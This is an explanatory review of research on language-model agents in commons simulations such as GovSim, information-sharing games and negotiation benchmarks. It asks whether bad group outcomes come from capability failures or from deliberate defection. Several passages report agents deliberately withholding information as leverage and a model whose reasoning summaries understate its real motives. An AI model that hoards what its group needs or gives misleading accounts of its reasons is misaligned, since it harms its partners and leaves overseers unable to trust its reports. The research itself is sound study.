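# Capability failures mistaken for conflict among language-model agents

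## What does it mean to mistake a capability failure for conflict?

A language-model agent is a large language model plus a harness, the software that lets it act (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*). On its own, the model only produces text. The harness prompts the model, reads its reply, applies the rules of the task, records the move and starts the cycle again. People increasingly use such agents where several of them shape one outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), an experiment on shared risk, gives budget allocation, shared computing and negotiation over common resources as examples.

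Researchers study these interactions by putting a few agents into a small simulated world with payoffs. Many of these worlds are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The standard two-player case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish choice is to defect rather than cooperate. In a commons game, the agents draw on a stock that regrows, and the sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in one period without shrinking the stock in the next. In a bargaining game, each side has a reservation value, the worst price or terms at which it still does at least as well as with no deal. A seller with a standing offer of $40 elsewhere has a reservation value of $40. If the buyer can pay up to $60, the zone of possible agreement is $40 to $60, the range of prices that leave both at least as well off as no deal. If the buyer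 can only pay up to $30, the zone is empty and walking away is the correct result.

When a shared stock runs out, a possible deal falls through or an agent breaks its word, people naturally describe it as selfishness or hostility, and the field's vocabulary makes this easy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that misses the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made one agent better off and none worse off. This definition depends only on the result, so two agents that both meant to share but miscounted would satisfy it. The paper treats failures through incompetence separately, but it classifies as conflict a set of commons simulations in which, according to *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), most models failed because they could not work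 out the long-term effects of their own actions.

A capability failure is a bad outcome that comes from what an agent could not understand, compute, remember or express, whatever it wanted. Deliberate defection is knowingly choosing an action that harms the group or breaks an agreement. Cooperative disposition is how inclined an agent is to help others or keep agreements when it understands the situation and is able to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a set of rating scales for the tendencies of AI systems, applies the same condition in its cooperativeness scale by assuming that the decision-maker has no capability limitation that harms the decision. An experimenter has to establish that this assumption holds before inferring an agent's disposition from its move.

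The word "wanted" also needs care. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that it is unclear what models want, or whether they would want money if they had bank accounts. They write instead that a model "acts as if" it values something, which is a claim only about its choices.

### One record, four causes

Suppose agents A and B share a well that holds twelve buckets of water. Whatever they leave in the evening doubles by morning, up to twelve buckets. The sustainability threshold is therefore six buckets a day, because the remaining six double back to twelve. Each agent has two turns a day. They talk and agree on "three buckets each". That evening, the record shows that A took six buckets and B took three. Three buckets remain, so the well starts the next day with six.

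Agent A may simply have wanted more water. It understood the agreement, saw that it could gain by breaking it, and did.

A may instead have expected B to cheat. With a partner it trusted, A would have stopped at three, but it predicted that B would take six and did not want to be left short. This is still deliberate defection, since A knew what it had agreed to, but it is poor evidence of greed. Perrault and Wilder's causal diagram of cooperation separates beliefs about the other agent from both the payoffs and any concern for the other's welfare.

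A third possibility is that A read "three each" as three per turn, and took three in the morning and three in the afternoon in good faith. A second failure, of arithmetic, then kept it from noticing that six buckets each would empty the well. A could also have taken six because it forgot its morning draw. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the harness puts back into the prompt, so if the harness leaves out the morning's move, A cannot know in the afternoon that it has already drawn its share. Misreadings like the first are not rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies logged runs and counts 98 in which the agents interpreted the task, its terms or the required answer differently, against 5 in which agents held incompatible positions and refused to revise them.

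Finally, A may have chosen to take three buckets but been recorded as taking six. If it wrote "That makes 6 between us, so I will take 3", a harness that picks out the first number in a reply would enter 6. Many harnesses also enter a default action when a reply is missing, unreadable or illegal. A blank reply would then look like greed if the default at this well were "take the maximum", and like restraint if it were "take nothing".

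So one number in a record can depend on what the agent wants, what it expects of others, what it can understand, compute and remember, or how the harness records it. A more detailed record helps a little. Three buckets in the morning and three in the afternoon would rule out the parsing error described above, while six in the morning and none later would be evidence against the "per turn" reading. Either pattern could still occur because A wanted more.

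Economists have long known that people's choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) therefore recommended asking people for their expectations directly, as probabilities, instead of assuming them. With language-model agents, an experimenter also cannot assume that the agent followed the rules of the game or that the recorded move is the one it chose. The record usually doesn't reveal these failures. In tests of multi-agent systems with the evaluation suite *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finished without any hard error signal, and language models acting as judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical material.

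Van Duijn and colleagues write that when a model fails to cooperate in a game that mixes common and private interests, "the reason is unclear", because the model may be bad at coordinating or may be reasoning strategically about its own gain. They conclude that failure in games of pure cooperation must be a lack of ability, since no agent in those games ever has a reason to defect. That conclusion seems too strong, as an experiment on free help discussed later shows.

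Experimenters can use several methods to distinguish the causes, but none is sufficient alone. A comprehension check is a question with a known answer that tests whether an agent has understood the rules, the payoffs or the history of play. For example, if A is asked "How many buckets may you take in a whole day?" and answers "six", it has misread the rule. An oracle is a source that gives an agent a correct answer it would otherwise have to work out, such as a line in the afternoon prompt stating that A has already drawn all three of its buckets. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one element of a setup, such as the parser, to see how much the result depended on it.

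The agents' results can be compared with two ceilings. The perfect-play ceiling is what a programmed policy achieves by playing the cooperative solution without error. At this well, that is six buckets a day for as long as the agents want the well to last. The instructed-cooperation ceiling is the best result the same agents reach when the experimenter tells them to pursue the group's interest. If A and B still draw only four buckets a day under that instruction, greed is a weak explanation for the two-bucket shortfall.

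A model can answer questions about a game correctly and still not use that understanding when it plays. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, groups of agents decide how much to contribute against a shared risk. When asked in separate calls, several models ranked the two available choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Most of the models contributed roughly the fair share even when there was no risk. A record that looks generous can therefore come from a fixed habit, and its cause is no more obvious than that of a record that looks greedy. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar gap in a coordination game where two players prefer different meeting places but would both rather meet than not. GPT-4 could predict the sensible pattern of taking turns but kept choosing its own favourite.

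### Why the cause matters

Each explanation of A's six buckets needs a different fix. If A was trying to get more water, a penalty or further training might change its choices, since both act on disposition. If A was guarding against B, it needs a way to see what B draws. If A misread or forgot the rule, it needs a clearer rule or a running tally. If the parser recorded the wrong number, the model needs no fix, and training on the faulty record would do harm because it would penalise A for writing "I will take 3".

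The cause of a behaviour also determines what to expect next. Perrault and Wilder give the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. An agent motivated by concern for its group should continue when the copy's rewards conflict with its own, but one that cooperates because copies usually share its goals should stop when those goals diverge. Perrault and Wilder found similar differences in motive between models that looked equally generous in a simulation where they earned credits to pay for their own upkeep. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any partner as highly as its own, and telling it that future partners would see its choices made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same for a partner described as having similar goals, but became more generous overall when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation was part of its motive. Perrault and Wilder caution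 that framing can change current models' behaviour dramatically, so the contrast may not hold in other settings.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a repair matches the cause of a failure. Ten copies of one model each needed pieces of information that other copies held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A programmed policy completed 204 tasks on average, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34 and the weaker o3-mini completed 103. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit, o3 reached 95% of the maximum possible with perfect play. When software did the asking and the agents only had to answer, it reached 15%. So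 o3 could do the work but did not share information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but could not do the work, reaching 26% in the first test and 86% in the second.

The remedies matched this division only in part. A small payment for each piece sent raised o3's output by 191%, while a three-line protocol (requesting what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting at once) raised it by 83%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol helped more than the payment, 21% against 10%. GPT-5-mini was the exception, because the automation test classified it as unwilling to share, at 95% and 19%, yet the protocol nearly doubled its output and helped more than the payment. The model may not have taken "cooperate" to mean "answer every request", in which case some of its apparent reluctance was a misunderstanding. A successful remedy is evidence of the cause but not proof, because the same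 remedy can work for different reasons.

Better models may also reduce one kind of failure while worsening the other. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to ease as communication and reasoning improve, but they warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when goals differ. A stronger model is less likely to misread "three each", but if it wants more water, it is also better at getting it. In a small sample of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, Yadav and colleagues found no reliable relation between general capability and group output (a correlation of 0.16). This result doesn't support the hope that models will cooperate better as they become more capable.

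### The two errors of attribution

One error is to see hostility in a mistake. Psychologists have studied this error in people using the term "noise", which means a gap between the outcome someone intended for a partner and the outcome the partner got, as when a network breakdown loses a reply to an e-mail. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that such accidents lowered cooperation when the partner played strict tit for tat, copying the other person's last move. The experiments in *How to cope with "noise" social dilemmas* found that accidents also damage people's belief that the partner means well. In the well example, B sees six buckets recorded against A's name and takes six the next morning, and the well is now dry. If the six was a parsing error, A kept its word and sees B break the agreement without provocation,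 so the record now contains a real defection that began as a software fault. Researchers who read the log afterwards can make the same mistake as B.

The opposite error is to excuse deliberate defection as a mistake, which is easy to do after finding a few parsing bugs. Some agents appear to withhold information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues read the private notes that their agents wrote before each move, and found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave it nothing to bargain for. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise associates failed cooperation in public goods games with self-interested optimisation. Giving such an agent a tally and a calculator would only help it work out more exactly how much it can still take.

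An agent's written reasoning is not enough to establish whether a failure came from conflict or from a lack of capability. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's notes may rationalise a choice without having produced it. Perrault and Wilder compared closed models' behaviour with the reasoning summaries those models return. In several settings, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choices while its summaries understated the motive or omitted it almost entirely. A stated plan to withhold is fairly strong evidence of conflict, but silence about motive is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

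## Why do shared resources collapse in simulations with language models?

Much of the research on language models and shared resources builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In most of their runs, the agents used up the resource, usually within the first month or two. In the abstract, Piatti and colleagues attribute the collapse to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their actions, but in the body of the paper they write only that it "may result from" this inability. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), an experiment with agents of unequal power, repeats the abstract's stronger claim.

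If the firmer version is right, the many collapses in GovSim are capability failures that look like greed. The results support this for some models, but for others they fit distrust or a habit of taking a lot at least as well.

### How GovSim works

Five agents, all running on the same model, play fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The lake starts full, and each month goes like this:

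1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The harness removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left.
3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons. Piatti and colleagues used the same numbers in two other scenarios. In the pasture scenario, shepherds put flocks on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution scenario, factory owners make widgets, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river.

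In month t, the sustainability threshold (the largest total catch that regrowth can replace) is

f(t) = max{ x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

where h(t) is the stock at the start of the month, x is the group's total catch and g is the growth rule. Since the fish double, the condition becomes 2(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most half of h. A full lake supports a total catch of 50 tons, or ten per agent. A lake with 60 tons supports 30, or six per agent.

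The agents have to work this out themselves. Their instructions explain the doubling rule, give one example of a month's fishing and state that each fisherman wants to optimise his income "in the long run over many months". Piatti and colleagues tried to word the instructions to avoid priming either cooperation or greed.

### What an agent gains by emptying the lake

If all five agents each catch ten tons a month for a year, each ends with 120 tons, but if they all ask for everything in the first month, each gets about 20 and the game ends.

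Now suppose that four agents take ten tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60. The fifth agent also ends up worse off, with 60 tons instead of 120. At ten tons a month, it would catch 60 tons in six months, so emptying the lake benefits it only if it expects cooperation to break down within that time. An agent that cares only about its own catch and trusts the others should therefore keep to ten tons a month. When a group empties the lake in the first month anyway, a mistake is a natural explanation.

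This argument doesn't cover milder overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take ten each. Forty tons remain and double to 80. If all five agents then take only six tons each, 50 remain, which double and fill the lake again. Over the two months, the overfisher has caught 26 tons and each of the others 16. If every agent had taken ten tons a month, each would have caught 20. A competent, selfish agent might well try overfishing this way if it expects the others to reduce their catch afterward to help the fish recover. So a sudden collapse is better evidence of error than a slow decline is.

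The argument also depends on trust, and the first harvest comes before the agents have communicated. If an agent expects the other four to ask for 25 tons each, it should expect the lake to be emptied whatever it does. Asking for ten tons would get it ten at most, while asking for 25 would get it 20 on average. Asking for 25 is therefore the better choice, even for an agent that would much rather preserve the lake.

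When every agent takes as much as it can, none of them can do better by holding back alone, so this behavior is a Nash equilibrium. A ton left in the lake becomes two tons, but if everyone takes as much as they can next month, the agent that left it gets back only a fifth of the two tons, or 0.4 tons for the one it gave up.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a game with settings under which rational, self-interested players would still sustain the shared reserve. If agents drain the reserve under those settings, rational self-interest can't explain it, and the paper interprets the depletion as a failure of coordination. The cause is harder to infer from GovSim's results, because agents might empty the lake through miscalculation or a well-reasoned fear that others will overfish.

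The agents' knowledge of when the game ends also matters. If they knew that month twelve was the last, they would have no reason to leave any fish uncaught that month. An agent that expected this would gain more by taking 60 tons in month eleven than by taking ten then and 20 in month twelve. The same reasoning applies to month ten, and so on back to the first month. GovSim's instructions avoid this problem by referring to "many months" and never mentioning twelve. An agent might still suspect that the simulation will be short, but it would have to expect less than six months of cooperation for taking the 60 tons to be the better choice.

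### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three stories. Only five models ever got through a full year:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs | Mean survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
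| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7% | 3.9 |

All the others, including GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude-3 models and every Llama and Mistral model, failed in every run. Most emptied the resource in the first month. These models are all more than two years old, so the figures don't describe current systems.

The stories have identical payoffs, but GPT-4-turbo kept the lake going in every run and the pasture in none. A fixed preference for income should have produced the same result in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. This fits a failure of understanding, but it doesn't explain why Claude-3 Opus did best in the pasture. The story may also change how a model predicts the people in it will behave. For example, it might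 predict worse behavior from factory owners than from fishermen.

Survival is also a crude measure of how well the agents understood the game. GPT-4o's agents kept the fishery from collapsing for twelve months in every run, but each caught only 71 tons out of a possible 120, or just under six tons a month. They may simply have copied the example in the instructions, in which five fishermen catch 30 tons between them, or six each.

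Other groups were too cautious because of faulty reasoning. In one conversation, GPT-4 agents had caught 49 tons in total. One correctly calculated that the lake would be back at 100 tons the next month but still warned that "we're cutting it close", and another proposed a limit of 40 tons. This was also a capability failure, but it reduced the agents' income without producing anything that looks like conflict, so people are unlikely to look for its cause.

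Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a selfish agent. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told that it only wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish remained and was willing to break rules. Across the three stories, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Every fishery run still lasted the full year, but no pasture or pollution run did. In those two stories, the resource typically collapsed within a month or two of the newcomer's arrival.

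A newcomer instructed to be greedy damaged the fishery, but the fishery survived. Five Llama-3-70B agents with neutral instructions emptied the same lake in the first month of every run. The groups also differed in other ways, since the newcomer's neighbours ran on a stronger model and were instructed to care about their village. Still, the comparison shows that a collapse is poor evidence of how selfish a group is.

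### Did the agents fail to calculate?

To find out which abilities matter, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests outside the game. Each test had 150 problems generated from a template, with stocks varying from 10 to 100 tons. They compared each model's accuracy with its average survival time in the game. R² is the share of the variation in survival between models that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for.

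- *Simulation dynamics:* if each fisherman catches M tons, how many tons will there be next month? (R² = 0.69)
- *Sustainable action:* how many tons would you catch this month? The answer counts as correct if it does not exceed the sustainable amount. (R² = 0.92)
- *Threshold with an assumption:* if everyone catches the same amount, what is the most each can catch without shrinking the stock? (R² = 0.76)
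- *Threshold without the assumption:* the same question, but the model has to decide for itself what the others will catch. (R² = 0.82)

These strong correlations are the main support for the view that the agents failed because they could not reason well enough. This argument has two problems.

The correlations are across models that differ in many ways at once. A model that is better at arithmetic is usually also larger and better at following instructions and holding a conversation. It may also have had more training in being considerate. Any of these differences could produce the same positive correlation, and the tests don't isolate their effects.

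The other problem is that the best predictor, the sustainable-action test, doesn't test calculation. It reuses the game's harvest prompt almost word for word and asks the model to choose. A model that understood the lake perfectly and wanted as much fish as possible would fail it. The R² of 0.92 shows only that models which take too much when asked once also take too much when asked every month, as one would expect whether the cause is ignorance, greed or distrust.

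The threshold tests are closer to pure calculation, and some models had the required ability but didn't use it. Llama-3-70B answered every fishery problem correctly when told to assume equal catches, and 76% of them without that instruction. When asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in only 4% of cases. In the pollution story, Claude-3 Opus scored 100% and 99% on the two threshold tests, but it chose a sustainable amount 10% of the time and ruined the river in the first month of every run.

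These models could calculate the threshold when asked to. They may not have done so when the question was "how many tons would you catch?", which would still be a capability failure, a failure to apply what they knew. Or they may have known the threshold but expected the others to ignore it, or put this month's income first. The test scores are consistent with all three explanations.

#### The universalization sentence

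Piatti and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, it read, "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The harness set F to the current sustainable catch. The idea comes from moral psychology, where "universalization" means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

On average, adding the sentence increased survival time by four months and each agent's total gain by 29 tons. The average excludes Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again, and two combinations of model and story that already had the maximum survival time. Piatti and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since the sentence makes the long-term consequences explicit.

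But the sentence does several things. It acts as an oracle by giving the agent the threshold, it reminds the agent that the stock can shrink, and its "if everyone" is a moral cue. All five agents get the same sentence, and although none of them is told this, an agent that finds a limit in its memory might guess that the others have seen it too. So a selfish agent, a confused one and a suspicious one could all improve after reading it.

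The average also hides large differences, which become clearer next to the threshold scores:

| Model and story | Threshold correct, equal catches assumed | Sustainable choice when asked | Survival (months) | Survival with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku, fishery | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, pasture | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, pollution | 26% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
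| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 97% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pollution | 97% | 3% | 1.0 | 12.0 |

Claude-3 Haiku's results in the fishery best support the capability explanation. The model could rarely calculate the threshold, but when it was given the threshold, it kept the fish stock from collapsing for a year in all five runs, catching 109 tons per agent. A model trying to take as much as possible would have had little reason to stop at the threshold.

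Llama-3-70B improved just as much in the fishery when the prompt included a sentence stating the threshold, even though it could already calculate that number every time. The sentence must have helped in some other way, either by bringing up the threshold at the right moment or by changing the model's goals or expectations. In the pasture, the same model got the same kind of sentence and still ruined the grass in the first month, so being able to calculate the threshold and having it in the prompt were not enough to prevent collapse.

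An ablation could separate these effects. One version of the prompt would include only the number ("a total catch of up to 50 tons leaves the stock unchanged"), and another only the moral question ("what if everybody did that?"). If the number alone prevented collapse, the obstacle was probably calculation. If the moral question alone prevented it, the model either already had the number or could work it out once the question prompted it to.

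#### Taking away the conversation

Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without it, the share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points, from roughly a quarter to just under half. Survival time fell by one month on average, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

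The average again combines very different results. With GPT-4o agents, the river lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without. The lake lasted the full year either way, although the agents overfished far more often without discussion. With Qwen-110B agents, the lake lasted longer without discussion, 10.2 months compared with 6.6, though with five runs per condition this may be noise.

Discussion can help because one agent can tell the others what the limit is, which fixes a failure of calculation, or because the agents can promise each other to respect it, which fixes a failure of trust. Removing the whole conversation takes away both, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also can't explain the most common failure in GovSim, where agents emptied the resource in the first month, before anyone had a chance to speak.

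### What the reproduction changed

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. The retested models passed or failed as they had in 2024. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 scored 119.4 tons per agent out of a possible 120. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but scored the full 120 with the universalization sentence.

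This confirms the original results for the fishery, the easiest scenario for most of the successful models. It doesn't test the pasture and pollution results, or the overall survival rates that depend on them.

Curvo and colleagues attribute the early collapses mainly to the agents' inability to talk before the first harvest. That can only be part of the explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo couldn't talk then either and still limited their harvests. The collapses must also depend on some difference between the models.

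The GPT-4o-mini runs offer a clue to what that might be. Every agent ended with exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. Perhaps the model divided the stock by five when it should have divided only the growth. An agent that made this mistake could help destroy the resource while trying to be fair, because five equal shares of the stock leave nothing to regrow.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group, which gives some idea of what GPT-4o-mini was trying to do. In two of the conversations they print, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke has just caught 20 tons while his four neighbours caught ten each. In one, he says he thought it "might help me get ahead". In the other, he calls the same catch "a good balance". The first explanation describes selfishness and the second a misjudgement. Luke gave both only after his neighbours asked about his catch, so neither is strong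 evidence of why he chose that amount.

After the other agents proposed a limit of ten tons, the GPT-4o-mini agents generally cut their catches to a sustainable level. An agent determined to take more than its share would have had less reason to change after one conversation, although a model that tends to agree with whoever is speaking would also have changed. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fish lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents out of five, they lasted the year in only one run out of three, because the first month's damage was often too great. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish were gone after a month.

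The most surprising result came from a reversed version of the game, in which the agents share a house that fills up with rubbish and have to take out enough of it, at some cost to themselves, to keep the house habitable. The mathematics is meant to be the same as in the fishery, but most of the models that had failed there succeeded in this version, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain, as an explanation.

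This difference between the games may simply reflect a tendency to name large numbers. A model with that tendency will empty a lake and keep a house clean, so it would look greedy in one game and public-spirited in the other without understanding either. The difference therefore may not count against the calculation account, even though a model that can't work out a threshold for fish shouldn't be able to work one out for rubbish.

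### Newer models

Most GovSim-style results for models from 2025 and 2026 come from modified versions of the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports that 72.5% of groups running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini reached the twelfth round of a similar fishery, and 52.5% did so without losing a member to starvation, a risk that the original game doesn't have. The best models of 2024 never lost the original lake, but because the games differ, these figures don't show whether models have improved or declined. They do show that collapse still happens, at least among the mostly small and mid-sized models in that experiment.

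Two other 2026 studies changed only the prompt, so the models' underlying ability can't explain any difference they found. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without conversation and compared two prompts. With the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best reply. With the second, each agent considered its own role and asked whether the task called for acting together, taking turns or dividing something up. Total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second.

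The first prompt's weaker result fits the view that distrust causes overfishing, because an agent that predicts what the others will do and responds to that prediction can reason its way to taking too much. But the second prompt also nearly gives the agents the answer, since it tells them that the team should split the resource into separate shares when one agent's gain is another's loss. The improvement could therefore come from less suspicion or from a better hint.

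In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that calculation alone doesn't explain collapse. They added a description of how the agents regarded one another, without changing GovSim's rules. Depending on the condition, the agents liked or disliked each other, trusted or distrusted each other's statements, or were open or closed to each other's proposals. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

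In groups of three, agents with good relations scored clearly higher on a combined measure of sustainability than agents with bad relations in ten of the twelve combinations of model and type of relation. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B, where the results were too noisy to show a clear difference. In an example from the first month, before the agents had any history with each other, a group with mixed feelings overfished while a group on good terms split a sustainable catch equally.

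The prompt told the agents to take these relations into account, so some of the effect may come from following instructions. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with good relations as with a prompt that didn't mention relations, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes scored worse with good relations. But the doubling rule and the threshold were the same in every condition. A model that sustains the fish population among friends and overfishes among enemies can evidently handle the arithmetic, so its overfishing needs another explanation.

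## Why do language-model negotiators break their own limits or miss possible deals?

In a bargaining game, an agent can do badly by ignoring its own limit, miscalculating it or defending it too stubbornly. The recorded outcome is often just a price or "no deal", which gives an observer little evidence of which mistake the agent made.

### One sale in four versions

If the seller of a machine has a reservation value of 90 and the buyer has one of 100, the zone of possible agreement is 90 to 100.

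In the first version, both sides know their limits and hold out for more. The seller insists on 98 and the buyer on 92 until time runs out. This is real toughness, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. The seller can't see the buyer's limit, and insisting on 98 may earn more on average if most buyers eventually give in. Even negotiators who calculate perfectly will lose some possible deals this way.

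In the second version, the machine is worth 85 to the buyer, and the spare parts that come with it are worth another 15. The buyer leaves out the parts and takes 85 as its limit. It turns down 90 and looks as stubborn to the seller as before. But this buyer would have paid 95 if it had added the two values correctly.

In the third version, the seller's 90 consists of 80 for making the machine and 10 for delivering it. The seller leaves out the delivery cost, takes 80 as its limit and accepts 85. It looks generous, but it has miscounted a loss of 5 as a gain of 5.

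In the last version, the limits are reversed. The seller needs at least 100 and the buyer can pay at most 90, so no price falls within both limits. If an agreeable pair met in the middle at 95, each would lose 5.

Three of these negotiations end without a deal, one because of hard bargaining, one because of an addition error and one because no deal was possible. A score that counts deals would rank all three below the negotiation in which the seller forgets the delivery cost and makes a deal, although that is the only case in which anyone loses money.

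### A counterpart with known limits

To tell such cases apart, an experimenter needs to know each side's limit and how the tested model's opponent chooses its offers. When two language models negotiate, nobody knows exactly how either one decides. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one of the models with a program, in a test called TERMS-Bench (Testbed for Economic Reasoning in Multi-turn Strategy).

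At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a hidden reservation value, urgency level and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas, with some randomness, then determine whether it accepts an offer, walks away or names a new price. GPT-5.2 puts each decision into words but can't change it.

The program never accepts or offers a price beyond its limit. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept when the price is good for it, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. It can walk away only in the second half of the negotiation, and only if the latest offer is beyond its limit. Its stance affects which tactics work against it. A conciliatory program responds well to firmness, while an aggressive one exploits quick concessions and punishes a refusal to move.

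The tested model plays the buyer or the seller for up to ten rounds. The harness gives the model its reservation value, the allowed price range, and the counterpart's prices and messages. Each round, the model offers a price, accepts or rejects.

Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of situation. In the first, the two sides' limits overlap. The second has the same overlap, but the counterpart is in more of a hurry. In the third, the limits don't overlap, so no deal is possible. Each situation was combined with six types of counterpart, which differ in how strongly they react to the model's recent offers and in how much their wording reveals. Every model played the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination. A deal was possible in 1,200 of them and impossible in the other 600.

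For comparison, they also tested three simple rules that concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to the negotiator's limit with each offer. A seller with a limit of 90 that opens at 150 and follows the 30% rule would offer 132, then about 119, then about 111. Its seventh offer would be about 97, inside the zone in the example above. The rule uses no information about the other side, but its offers can never fall below 90.

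### How often do models miss deals or break limits?

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models that were leading systems at the time, plus GPT-4o-mini as a weaker reference. In the table, "gains kept" is the negotiator's average share of the zone of possible agreement in the deals it closed. For example, a seller with a limit of 90 who gets 97 from a buyer with a limit of 100 keeps 70%.

| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Gains kept in closed deals | Negotiations with a critical violation |
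|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 1.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 0% |
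| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Fixed 10% rule | 94.5% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Fixed 1% rule | 92.2% | 29.6% | 0% |

The leading models rarely missed a possible deal, while GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of them. Its negotiations were much shorter than those of the other models, and it seems to have given up on deals that it could have had by continuing to make offers within its limit. Toughness doesn't seem to explain the missed deals, because a tough negotiator should at least do well in the deals it closes, and GPT-4o-mini kept a smaller share than the 30% rule did. Slow concessions don't explain them either, since even the rule that barely moves closed 92.2%.

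A critical violation is an offer or acceptance beyond the model's own limit, a price outside the allowed range, or an invalid action, such as accepting before there is an offer. Seven of the 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, had none. The percentages for the other six come to 101 negotiations out of 23,400, or about 0.4%. Qwen3.6-Plus, the worst of the leading models, had a violation in about one of every 50 negotiations. So violations are now rare when the prompt states the limit. The true rate of limit-breaking is probably lower, because the measure also counts formatting mistakes.

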